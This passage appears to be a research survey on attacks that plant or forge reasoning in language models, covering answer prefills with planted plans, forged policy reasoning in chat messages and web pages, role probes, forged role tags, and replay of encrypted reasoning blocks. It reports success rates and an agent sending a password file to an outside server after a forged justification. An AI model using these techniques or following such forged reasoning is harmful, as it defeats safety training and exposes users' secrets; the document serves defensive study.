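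The planted reasoning also reduced the benefit of a tailored prefix. Tailoring raised DeepSeek's rate by 37 points without the planted reasoning, but by only 11 points with it. On Gemini, the tailored prefix did slightly worse than the fixed one when the reasoning was included. The planted reasoning and the tailored prefix both identify the harmful task the model has supposedly agreed to do, so they may have partly overlapping effects.

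### Partial compliance

The partial hits show that a prefix doesn't always make a model give the whole answer. With the fixed prefix alone, DeepSeek's answers to 22% of requests were partial hits, more than in any other condition. In one example with a tailored prefix, it began a tutorial on counterfeit goods, then called the idea terrible and stopped. This resembles the recoveries in the mathematics experiments.

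Planted reasoning reduced DeepSeek's partial hits with the fixed prefix from 22% to 3%. The share of requests that produced some harmful text, counting both hits and partial hits, rose from 41% to 68%. This 27-point increase is smaller than the 46-point increase in hits alone, so much of the effect may have come from keeping the model going after it had started to comply.

Claude Haiku 4.5's hit rate never exceeded 1%, but it occasionally started to comply and then stopped. Planted reasoning raised its partial hit rate from 2% to 8% with the fixed prefix and from 1% to 5% with the tailored one.

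Brůna and colleagues expected models with an exposed reasoning field to resist a plain prefix better, because the trace would give them a chance to reconsider. DeepSeek did resist the fixed prefix better than Gemini (19% against 78%), which they regard as partial support. But two models can differ in many other ways, including their safety training.

### How far do these results reach?

Only DeepSeek's results come from an actual reasoning field. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* explains that Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefill only when its reasoning is switched off. The Haiku tests must therefore have run without reasoning, and the planted section was ordinary answer text with tags around it. Haiku's low rates are good evidence that it resists prefills, but they don't show how it would respond to a change in its real trace.

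The same doubt applies to Gemini. Its planted reasoning was also a prefill, and no condition supplied the same plan without the imitation tags. Gemini may have treated the plan as its own reasoning or as a longer, more detailed start to its answer. The rise from 78% to 99% is worrying either way, but it would be an effect of reasoning as such only if Gemini treated the plan as its own reasoning.

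Humans checked little of the scoring. One of the researchers rescored the 100 DeepSeek answers with the fixed prefix and planted reasoning, and agreed with the automatic judge on 92. The average difference was 0.09 on the three-point scale, so only one of the eight disagreements can have been between a hit and a miss. Errors of that size couldn't explain the jump from 19% to 65%, but they could explain the difference between 97% and 99%. Nobody rescored the Gemini or Claude answers in this way, and the model that judged DeepSeek's answers was the same one that wrote them.

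All the requests came from a single 2023 collection, so newer models may have been trained on similar requests. The study used one planted plan per request, and a better-written plan might have worked without a prefix. Newer Claude and Gemini models reject prefills, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on them in the same way.

### Why did planted reasoning fail on its own?

Brůna and colleagues attribute the failure to where the planted text ends. In the refund example, suppose the trace ends with "The order qualifies for a refund." The answer hasn't begun, so the agent could still open with an approval, a question or an apology. If a prefill instead starts the answer with "I have approved your refund of", the agent will almost certainly continue with an amount.

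A plan for a harmful task ends with a complete sentence or a closing tag, so many tokens could plausibly come next, including those that safety training has taught the model to use to start a refusal. An unfinished phrase of agreement leaves fewer choices, and most of them continue the agreement. In one pair of responses to the same request for a phishing email, with the same planted plan, DeepSeek refused when the plan stood alone and wrote the email when the fixed prefix followed it.

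In the notation used earlier, with *q* for the prompt and *r*′ for the planted trace, let *s* be the answer prefix. The probability that the next token begins a refusal is

R = Σᵥ p(v | q, r′, s), summed over the tokens v that begin a refusal

On this account, *R* should be high when *s* is empty and low when *s* is an unfinished agreement. But a wide choice of next tokens can't by itself explain a success rate near zero. If refusals and agreements were both likely, a model that samples its tokens should have agreed some of the time. Most of the probability must have been on tokens that led to refusal, so the model's safety training still worked after the model had read the plan.

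The study did not measure these probabilities. It offers as support the high success rates when a prefix follows the plan, but those are among the results that the account is supposed to explain. Several experiments could test it:

- Because DeepSeek V4 Flash has public weights, researchers could measure *R* directly in all six conditions and see whether success rises as *R* falls.
- They could cut off the planted plan in the middle of a sentence and add no prefix. Success should then rise.
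- They could complete the prefix and end it with a full stop. Success should then fall.
- They could use an unfinished prefix that agrees to nothing, to separate the effect of the incomplete sentence from that of the agreement.

The account explains why the plan needs a prefix, but not why the prefix works so much better with the plan. The fall in DeepSeek's partial hits suggests that the plan matters after the first few words, when the model might otherwise stop. Testing the same prefix after an unrelated trace of the same length would show whether the plan's content is responsible for the improvement.

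### Can a model decide to refuse inside its trace?

A model without a reasoning trace has to decide whether to refuse when it begins its answer, but a reasoning model could decide earlier. *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations* presents evidence that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model from 2025, decides while writing its trace.

The researchers found a pattern, or direction, in the model's activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes each token) that predicts whether the model will refuse or comply. They call it the "caution" direction because it corresponds to cautious reasoning in the text. When they removed it from the activations, the model complied with more harmful requests. Changing the activations only for tokens in the reasoning trace was enough to control the final answer. They also used the direction to improve attacks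 that change only the prompt.

DeepSeek V4 Flash refused even after it was given a fully compliant plan. This seems to conflict with the idea that a model decides whether to comply in its trace, since replacing the trace should then replace the decision. But the activation-editing experiment removed the caution directly, whereas the planted plan only gave the model text that contained no caution. The model still computes its own activations from that text and the harmful request, and both may trigger caution.

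A larger model may also decide at more than one point whether to comply. DeepSeek V4 Flash could refuse at the start of its answer, and sometimes partway through, regardless of what its trace had concluded. The activation study suggests that safety training concentrated on the first words of the answer would miss part of the decision process, but it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and doesn't establish where larger reasoning models decide.

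### Automated search for planted reasoning

Brůna and colleagues used plans that another model had written without regard to whether they would work. In November 2026, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026), in *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, reported results from an automated search for more effective ones. They placed the traces it found where the target's own reasoning would begin and let the target continue. The targets were four open-weight models that they ran on their own hardware:

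| Model | Ordinary harmful request | With planted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 22% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24% | 74% |

These figures show how often at least one of five attempts succeeded, so they are higher than rates for a single attempt. If five attempts were independent and each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time:

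1 − (1 − 0.35)⁵ ≈ 0.88

Real attempts at the same request aren't fully independent, so this only illustrates the size of the difference. Planted reasoning also raised the success rate when the researchers allowed only one attempt. Two automatic judges had to agree that a response was harmful, a stricter rule than the single judge in the September study.

The search used a model with 8 billion parameters and never queried the target models, yet the traces worked on models about four times that size. A provider that watches for repeated failed attempts would therefore not detect an attacker's preparation. Two earlier attacks that do query their targets scored at most 16 points higher on each model, although each method used its own set of requests.

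In this study, planted reasoning worked without the answer prefix that had seemed essential in September. Three differences may explain this. The targets were already easier to jailbreak, since each complied with at least 20% of the ordinary requests at least once in five attempts. The search also selected for traces without refusals or safety warnings. Finally, the targets continued the planted trace, while the September plans ended with a sentence that closed the reasoning. A model that continues a harmful trace adds more harmful reasoning of its own before it answers.

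The scoring may also contribute. The judges read everything the target wrote after the planted text, so harmful material in the continued reasoning could count even if the answer was more cautious. No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the traces from the automated search, with and without a closing sentence, and scoring only its answers.

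Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues suspect that fixed safety training may not be enough against this kind of attack. They propose strictly separating the part of the context that holds reasoning from anything a user can write. They also propose "circuit breakers", which would monitor the trace as the model writes it and interrupt harmful reasoning.

Brůna and colleagues recommend that input filters check prefixes and reasoning fields as well as the user's message, though they warn that filters add overhead and that attackers can target them too. They take Haiku 4.5's results as evidence that a provider can make a model resistant even while its API accepts prefills. They link these results to the ability of some recent Claude models to notice altered messages. They reported their findings to the affected providers on May 20, 2026. Google banned prefills more widely in July but gave no reason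 in its announcement.

Separation, filters and circuit breakers all depend on the software that serves the model, so someone who hosts an open-weight model can switch them off. The only remaining obstacle is whatever resistance the model learned in training.

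## Why do models mistake outside text for their own reasoning?

A model can mistake text in an ordinary message or web page for its own reasoning if the text sounds like its own notes. An attacker therefore doesn't need to write into the reasoning trace, so banning prefills doesn't stop forged reasoning.

In work published at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, Ye and colleagues measured how often such forged reasoning works and examined the models' internals to find out why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, an informal write-up, that they developed the attack in late 2025 for OpenAI's red-teaming contest, a competition to find ways to make a model misbehave, and that they won.

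### Forged reasoning in a chat message

A helper model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a harmful request and samples of the target model's reasoning. It wrote a passage in the same style, concluding that some policy permitted the request. The researchers then sent the request and the passage to the target model in a single user message.

The tests used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a public test set, on six OpenAI models. Without forged reasoning, bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time (the jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's own reports). With forged reasoning, the success rate passed 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and ranged from 17% to 52% on the three GPT-5 models (nano, mini and full size). Among models from other companies, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

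Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, counting only those that supplied what the harmful request asked for. In the example the paper prints, gpt-oss-20b first wrote its own trace, which repeated the forged policy and reasoned from it, and then complied.

### Forged reasoning on a web page

In the second experiment, an agent with access to a command line and a file of simulated passwords had to summarise a Wikipedia page. The example task prompt warned it about malicious commands in the page. Each of 100 pages contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. In one version the command stood alone, and in the other a paragraph of forged reasoning followed it. The judge counted any attempt to send the file, even if the upload failed.

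The command alone worked 0–2% of the time on five of the models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning, it worked 56–70% of the time on all six. In one transcript, the agent noted in its reasoning that uploading secrets was not allowed, then followed the forged argument that this upload was an exception.

The GPT-5 models therefore did worse as agents than they had in chat. This may be because a request for drug synthesis is suspicious whoever sends it, while a request to back up a file is wrong only if it comes from a stranger. A model that loses track of who sent the backup request has little else to tell it that the request is wrong. The refund agent would have the same problem, since approving refunds is part of its job.

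### Does the argument matter, or the style?

Ye and colleagues tested whether forged reasoning works by persuading the model. They wrote forgeries with absurd justifications, in which the policy allowed the request because the user owned a lucky coin, had a dog or was wearing a green shirt. These succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications, which rules out the idea that the models weigh the argument on its merits.

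The content of a forgery may still matter. Even the absurd forgeries stated a rule, applied it and reached a verdict. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to reason about safety policies in their traces before answering, so the models had learned to act on this sequence. A forgery with no rule at all might be less effective.

The other test kept the argument and changed its style. The helper model rewrote each forgery in ordinary prose, without the terse fragments and stock phrases typical of the target's traces. The attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewritten passages still claimed that a policy permits the request, so that claim alone doesn't explain why the attack works.

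A full rewrite can change more than style. The helper model was told to avoid repetition as well as unusual wording, so its versions may have been less insistent. Replacing only the phrase "The user", which is common in gpt-oss-20b's traces, avoids most of this problem, and it still cut success on that model from 61% to 42%.

### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues then looked for the effect of style inside the models. They built role probes, classifiers that estimate which role a model's internal state assigns to a piece of text. The procedure has four steps:

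1. Take 250 passages of ordinary text, each 1,024 tokens long, that contain no conversation.
2. Make five copies of each passage and put each copy inside the tags for a different role: system, user, reasoning, answer or tool.
3. Run the copies through the model and record each token's hidden state, meaning its activations at a given layer. Leave out the tags themselves.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell from a token's hidden state which tags surrounded it.

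The classifier multiplies the hidden state *h* by a set of learned weights **w** for each role, adds a constant *b*, and turns the five totals into probabilities:

P(role | h) = exp(**w**_role · h + b_role) / Σₛ exp(**w**ₛ · h + bₛ), summed over all five roles *s*

A token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", is its probability for the reasoning role, P(reasoning | h). If a token's total were 3 for reasoning and 0 for each of the other four roles, its score would be e³/(e³ + 4), or about 83%. A passage's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

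The copies have to be identical because reasoning tags in real conversations always surround text that sounds like reasoning. A classifier trained on those conversations could rely on the wording and ignore the tags. With identical wording, the classifier had to learn the effect of the tags alone.

The researchers tried the probe on a short conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. They left the words unchanged and varied the tags:

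| Tags | Average score of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text scored 3% and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could separate the roles. But removing the tags around the reasoning, or replacing them with user tags, hardly changed its score. The style of the text produced the same internal signal as the tags, and the signal followed the style when the two conflicted.

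A larger test on user text gave a similar result. In 200 conversations on four models, text written by users kept a user score of 76–88% inside tool tags. Its tool score rose from 0–5% inside user tags but stayed below 20% inside tool tags. The tags had some effect, but far too little to separate a stranger's command on a web page from a user's request.

According to the write-up, every model tested clearly separated user text from answers, but fewer separated reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b did so unusually well. Using gpt-oss-20b may therefore have made the effect look cleaner than it would in other models.

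The probe's score might also reflect what kind of text the model expects next, rather than who the model treats as the author of the current text. A hidden state helps the model predict the next token, and reasoning tags make reasoning-like words more likely to follow. Text in a reasoning style would have the same effect with or without tags. To distinguish the two interpretations, we need to test whether the score is connected to what the model trusts.

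### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

In the chat attacks on gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine traces. The score started low and rose as the model read more of a passage. Versions of the forged reasoning in ordinary prose averaged only 29%.

Ye and colleagues pooled 626 attempts, half with the original forgeries and half with the rewritten ones, and grouped them by score. Attack success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. This rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because pooling accounts for much of it. The original forgeries succeeded over 80% of the time on this model, and the rewritten ones about 10%, so a score that only separated the two kinds would produce almost the same range.

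Removing one feature of the style at a time gives a better test:

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into standard prose | 42% | 26% |
| Remove all these features | 20% | 10% |

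The score and the success rate fall together across all six conditions. The success rate starts at 61%, lower than the over 80% that the paper gives for the same model in its main test, so the pattern is more informative than the exact levels.

The often-quoted rise from 2% to 70% comes from a different experiment, which used ordinary injections, not forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into 212 wrappers, some claiming that the text came from the user and others that it came from a tool. They hid these in web pages and ran 1,000 attempts on a gpt-oss-20b agent. The command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Stating in plain text that a user had written the command could raise its user score.

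Wrappers that name the user might be better attacks for reasons unrelated to the score, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression that controls for the role each wrapper claimed. In this regression, each 10-point rise in the user score multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601, from a coefficient of 6.01). For a wrapper that presents the command as the assistant's words, raising the score from 20% to 50% would raise the predicted success rate from 28% to 70%.

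These experiments support part of the causal claim. Changing the style of the text changed the attack's success rate, but the experiments have not shown that role confusion caused the change. Claiming in plain prose that a policy permits something is a familiar trick, and safety training may have taught the models to refuse it. The same claim in clipped notes may succeed because the style is unfamiliar, not because the model mistakes the notes for its own reasoning. In that case, the reasoning score would fall along with the success rate without causing the drop.

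Ye and colleagues changed only the text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could leave the text alone, shift the model's hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction, and see whether the attack's success rate changes. Zhao and colleagues did a similar experiment on a related attack, puzzle padding. They intervened on selected attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, and confirmed that those heads helped cause the failures. The "caution" experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also edited activations.

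A linear probe can predict a model's behaviour well without having found a single, stable feature that controls it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. On gpt-oss-20b, the probes reached 93% balanced accuracy, but a probe trained at the end of the system message and tested at another position did little better than chance.

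An outside test in October 2026 gives the theory some support. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted role probes and four other methods to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Gupta and Tembey gave each model 2,000 injection attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, then compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

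| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

As the theory predicts, the role probe responded more strongly to attacks that worked, though only slightly on Gemma. Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention moves away from the trusted task, separated successful attacks better on both models, even though it doesn't measure roles. Gupta and Tembey don't consider their work a strict reproduction. Their probe measured resemblance to system text, not to reasoning, and they had strengthened some of the attacks in advance.

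### Earlier attacks with mock reasoning and forged tags

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues put imitation reasoning in a user's message before Ye and colleagues did. Their February 2025 paper, *H-CoT*, describes an attack on OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The attack presents a dangerous request as educational and adds an altered version of the model's own thinking, according to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated). The survey reports that refusals fell from 98% to below 2%.

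H-CoT combines a disguise with mock reasoning, so we can't attribute that fall to the reasoning alone. The attack has remained fairly effective. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) ran it for comparison on six reasoning models, including GPT-5, and found success rates of 36% to 92%. Compared with H-CoT, Ye and colleagues contribute less through their attack itself than through controlled changes to its style and argument.

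A second line of work forges the tags instead of the style. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, hid commands in tool results and wrapped them in imitation system and user tags. On three models with reasoning tags, they also tried adding a single word of agreement inside forged reasoning tags. They used two collections of agent tasks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and counted an attack only if the agent carried out every step:

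| Model and test | Plain command | Forged role tags | Forged role tags and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, InjecAgent | 8.5% | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, AgentDojo | 17.5% | 54.8% | 66.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, InjecAgent | 0.0% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.5, InjecAgent | 0.0% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| GLM-4.5, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 20.3% | 24.8% |

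The forged role tags accounted for most of the increase in attack success rate. The added reasoning changed the rate by between −3 and +12 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the reasoning was a single word that gave no justification and had little room to imitate the model's style. A forged conversation of several turns, in which an imaginary user and assistant agree on the action, was often more effective. On InjecAgent, it raised GLM-4.5's rate to 71.5%.

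These results are compatible with the tomato conversation, where the tags hardly mattered. There the tags contradicted the style of the text, while in ChatInject the forged tags and the wording of the command both suggested that the text came from the user. In both cases, models mistook the source of the text despite its genuine outer tag.

Chang and colleagues also found that an attack can work with tags that only resemble the target model's own. Using Qwen3's tags raised the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1.4% to 27.4% on InjecAgent, but only from 8.2% to 10.1% on AgentDojo. Attacks with a tenth of the tag characters changed were still more effective than a plain command, so a filter that deletes only exact tags would miss them.

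Exact tags can nevertheless have an effect of their own. GLM-4.5 followed 57% of the InjecAgent commands wrapped in its own tags, but fewer than 1% of those wrapped in any other model's. In some open-weight systems, a typed tag becomes the same reserved token that the serving software uses for a real one. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested a defence that prevents this. On some models, an instruction to treat the user's message as data stopped a plain injection but not a forged turn. Removing the reserved token then stopped the forged turn. Hosted services usually break typed tags into ordinary characters, but this doesn't affect forged reasoning, which contains no tags.

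### Do newer models resist forged reasoning?

In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models can mostly resist the attack, though they give no success rates. They think these models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, but still can't identify the source of a passage. If so, text that imitates a model's reasoning more closely could make the attack work again.

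They also argue that this kind of resistance has a drawback, because a model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own has to distrust both. It then spends effort checking conclusions it has already reached, and its trace becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do. The experiments on altered mathematics suggest that some distrust is worth the effort, but distrust helps less with facts the model can't recompute, such as whether a manager approved an exception.

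Forged reasoning stored in an agent's memory may be harder to resist. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) found that reworded forgeries succeeded 98–100% of the time on GPT models, including GPT-4o, but only 44% of the time on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. It concludes that the threat grows as models improve. Three models, at least two of them from 2024, are too few to establish that trend, and the write-up's account of current closed models is evidence against it. The result does suggest that models can trust a passage because of where it is stored as well as how it sounds.

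The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) recommended the paper in a blog post, *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, where readers raised two objections. One reader compared role tags to in-band signalling, the practice of sending control signals through the same channel as the content, which engineers already knew to avoid. Another doubted the proposed remedy, arguing that models, like people, will never identify speakers infallibly, so defenders should rely on verification outside the model. The second objection is persuasive for actions such as payments. Better role perception would reduce successful forgeries, but the shop would still want to check the delivery date against its own records.

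### Why did planted reasoning fail where forged reasoning worked?

Brůna and colleagues found that planted reasoning had almost no effect without an answer prefix, even when it was placed in DeepSeek's real reasoning field. Ye and colleagues, however, overcame refusals with forged reasoning placed in the user's message. The two teams used different models, requests and forged text, so any explanation for their different results is an inference.

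Style is the obvious explanation for the different results, but probably not the whole one. Ye and colleagues imitated each target's way of reasoning, while the plans in the API study came from an unrelated model, with no attempt to match the target's style. If style matters more than tags, a plan in the wrong style could fail even in the right field. But forgeries in ordinary prose still succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with 0–1% for the planted plans.

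The passages also differed in content, as the forgeries gave a reason why the request was allowed, whereas the plans described how to carry it out. A model can treat a plan as workable and still refuse to follow it. The absurd justifications show that the reason needn't be good, but they don't show that a forgery can work without one.

How the text ended may also matter. The planted plans closed the reasoning, so the model could still begin its answer with a refusal. A forgery in a user's message comes before the model starts to think. The model then writes its own trace, and if that trace accepts the forged policy, the answer follows from reasoning the model itself produced. This explanation would also fit *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, in which planted reasoning worked without a prefix when the target continued the trace. A conclusion stated at the end of the reasoning may also influence the answer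 by itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found, in one arithmetic test, that all 200 answers matched the size of a wrong result stated at the end of the supplied reasoning. But its models were small, and accepting a wrong number is very different from dropping a refusal.

Finally, the models may differ. OpenAI's models of late 2025 reasoned in a distinctive style and often consulted policy, and a forger could copy both traits. The three models in the API study may have had better defences against this kind of text. But forgeries also succeeded on GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, so OpenAI's training is unlikely to be the only cause.

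An experiment on gpt-oss-20b could separate most of these explanations, because anyone can run the model and edit its trace. Researchers would vary whether the same passages appear in the user's message or the trace, whether they are written in the model's own style or plain prose, and whether the trace is left open or closed. If style is decisive, a passage that imitates the model's style well should work even in a closed trace. If the model has to reason its own way to compliance, that passage should work only when the trace is left open.

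## Do encrypted and signed reasoning blocks prevent tampering?

The encrypted reasoning blocks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send to clients prevent an outsider from changing "70 days" to "12 days" in the refund agent's reasoning. Whether they also prevent replay depends on what else the provider checks when a client returns a block.

### Why the client carries a trace it can't read

Providers want to keep traces secret without storing them. Secrecy mainly protects against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Panfilov and colleagues explain that a trace is better training material than an answer because the model being trained can imitate each step. Traces may also contain harmful details that a model leaves out of its answer.

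The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, for example when the refund agent receives an order record it requested. A stateless API keeps no copy of that reasoning, and some customers use a zero-retention mode that rules out storing one, so the client has to store the encrypted trace and send it back with the next request.

According to the newsletter ByteByteGo, Anthropic calls the field that holds the reasoning block "signature", OpenAI calls it "encrypted_content" and Google calls it "thinkingSignature". The word "signature" is misleading because only the provider can verify these blocks, whereas anyone with the right public key can verify a true digital signature. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green reports that he tested Anthropic's field and found that it contained no actual signature and behaved like the output of authenticated encryption.

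### What authenticated encryption guarantees

Authenticated encryption hides a text and also protects it against undetected changes. The common form, authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), can be written as

(c, t) = Enc(K, n, r; d)

Here *K* is the provider's secret key and *r* is the trace. The nonce *n* is a value used only once, so that two identical traces produce different blocks. The associated data *d* consists of fields that stay readable but that nobody can change unnoticed. The output is the encrypted text *c* and a tag *t*, a short code computed from all the other values. When the block comes back, the provider computes

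Dec(K, n, c, t; d) = r if the tag is valid, and "reject" otherwise

Changing a single bit of *c*, *n* or *d* makes the tag invalid. An attacker without the key can only guess a new tag, and for a 128-bit tag each guess has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

A valid tag therefore proves that someone with the key created the block and that nobody has altered it since. The tag limits where the block can be used only if *d* specifies where the block belongs. Panfilov and colleagues say that block headers can contain the model's name, the block type, a version number and a key identifier, none of which identifies a customer or a conversation. The block from the imaginary shop with the 90-day return period would pass the check in the real shop's conversation because it is genuine.

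### Green's replay tests

In Green's experiments of May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rejected edited reasoning blocks but accepted replayed ones, even across accounts. Green couldn't combine protected fields from two different blocks, but he could send whole blocks back in the wrong order. OpenAI also accepted replays across models, while Anthropic's models were more restrictive.

An API can accept a block without the model using it, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one test, however, he took a block of reasoning about a social security number from one session and replayed it in a new session on another account. GPT-5.5 then produced the same number without being asked for it, evidently because it had read the replayed trace.

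Green inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers. If every account had its own key, and the server always used the key of the account making the request, a block from another account would fail. But the test doesn't prove that there was only one key, because a server could also keep separate keys and choose between them by the identifier in the block's header. In either case, the server didn't check whether the block belonged to the account that sent it.

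An earlier incident report suggests otherwise. LiteLLM, which makes software for distributing requests among AI services, wrote in March 2026 that only an API key from the organisation that generated OpenAI's encrypted items could decrypt them. Its software had sent follow-up requests to deployments under other organisations, and decryption failed. OpenAI's behaviour may have changed by May or may have differed between deployments. In July, Panfilov and colleagues got the same result as Green.

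OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his findings, and his scripts reached the company too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called this a fine decision, apart from its reliance on application developers. He had not found a way to do serious damage with a replay, but he still advised both companies to prevent replays across sessions and accounts before someone else found one.

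### Which blocks worked where in July 2026

Panfilov and colleagues also tested Google and a wider range of models. The rules for moving blocks between models differed by provider:

| Provider | Which models could use another model's blocks? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every tested model could use every other's, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's |
| OpenAI | The three GPT-5.6 models could use each other's and those of older models; the older models could use only their own |
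| Google | Every tested model could use every other's |

The position of a replayed block also mattered. Every tested GPT and Gemini model accepted a block in the current turn, where the model continues directly from the supplied reasoning to its answer. Among the Claude models, only the 4.5 generation did. Replaying a block in an earlier turn worked only on models that keep reasoning from earlier turns in context, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series.

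If reasoning blocks work across models, a replay attacker can choose which model writes the trace. A weaker model might reach a false conclusion, or accept a hidden instruction, that the stronger target would have rejected.

The strongest evidence that models read replayed blocks comes from extraction. Panfilov and colleagues gave a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same provider and got the weaker model to write out the contents. They did this for 120 programming problems per source model and compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. The median ratio was 1.00 at each provider, and 82% to 89% of the traces came within 5% of their original length. Such close matches would be very unlikely if the weaker model were inventing the text, though they don't prove that every word is right.

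The team also decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 agent sessions published on GitHub and Hugging Face. They recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords from genuine user sessions. About 5% of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. Some secrets leaked because the model, when asked to clean up the session, listed them in its trace while working out what to remove. The user could delete them from the visible text but couldn't see them in the block.

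Others were already using replay on a large scale. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 1 and counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, but published no technical evidence for this. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption"; they didn't need to, because the model decrypted the blocks for them.

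### How context binding works

Context binding ties a block to the place where the model produced it. Panfilov and colleagues propose adding identifiers for the user or conversation, and a hash of the prompt and preceding history. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes. With the model's name included, the block becomes

Enc(K, n, r; d), where d = (account, conversation, model, H(preceding messages))

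When a block comes back, the provider works out *d* again from the request it has just received. If any part differs from the original, the tag is invalid. The table shows which value stops matching in each case:

| What happens to the block | What no longer matches |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the encrypted trace | The encrypted text and its tag |
| Someone moves the block to a later point in the same conversation | Hash |
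| Someone edits an earlier message and leaves the block alone | Hash |
| Someone replays it in another conversation on the same account | Conversation and, usually, hash |
| Someone replays it from another account | Account, and usually conversation and hash |
| The client sends it to a different model | Model |
| Someone deletes the block | Nothing, because there is no tag left to check |

If the refund customer inserts the imaginary shop's block into the real shop's conversation, the provider computes the hash from the real shop's instructions, which allow 30 days. The result differs from the hash in the block, so the check fails.

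Some of these values are more reliable than others. The provider knows the account from the API key and the model from the request it is serving, and it computes the hash from the messages. But in a stateless API the conversation identifier comes from the client, and an attacker who controls the client can copy an old one. The provider therefore has to rely mainly on the hash to tell conversations apart.

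The account check is still necessary alongside the hash. If the customer learns the shop's exact instructions, they can reproduce the whole conversation in their own account. If the agent misreads the delivery date once in ten thousand attempts, as in the earlier example, the customer needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of getting a block with that mistake. The hash will match because every preceding message is the same, so only the account check can detect the replay.

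The provider can also store these values inside the encrypted text and compare them after decryption. OpenAI may have needed to do this if, as Green guessed, its blocks followed Fernet, a public encryption format with no separate slot for associated data.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's version of context binding is called preserved thinking. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its developer documentation, a block depends on the system prompt, the tool definitions and every earlier message. A support article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains which accounts the rule covers:

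| Model | Check on preceding messages | Block works only in its own or a linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since August 31, 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees most distillation-related abuse there. That choice suits distillation, where the attacker owns the account, better than it suits tampering by outsiders. If the refund customer attacks the shop, the age of the shop's account determines whether the check applies. Under the published rules, a shop that opened its account in July 2026 and uses Opus 5.5 gets neither protection. An Opus 5.5 block replayed from another account could still reach the shop's agent unless Anthropic has other checks it doesn't describe.

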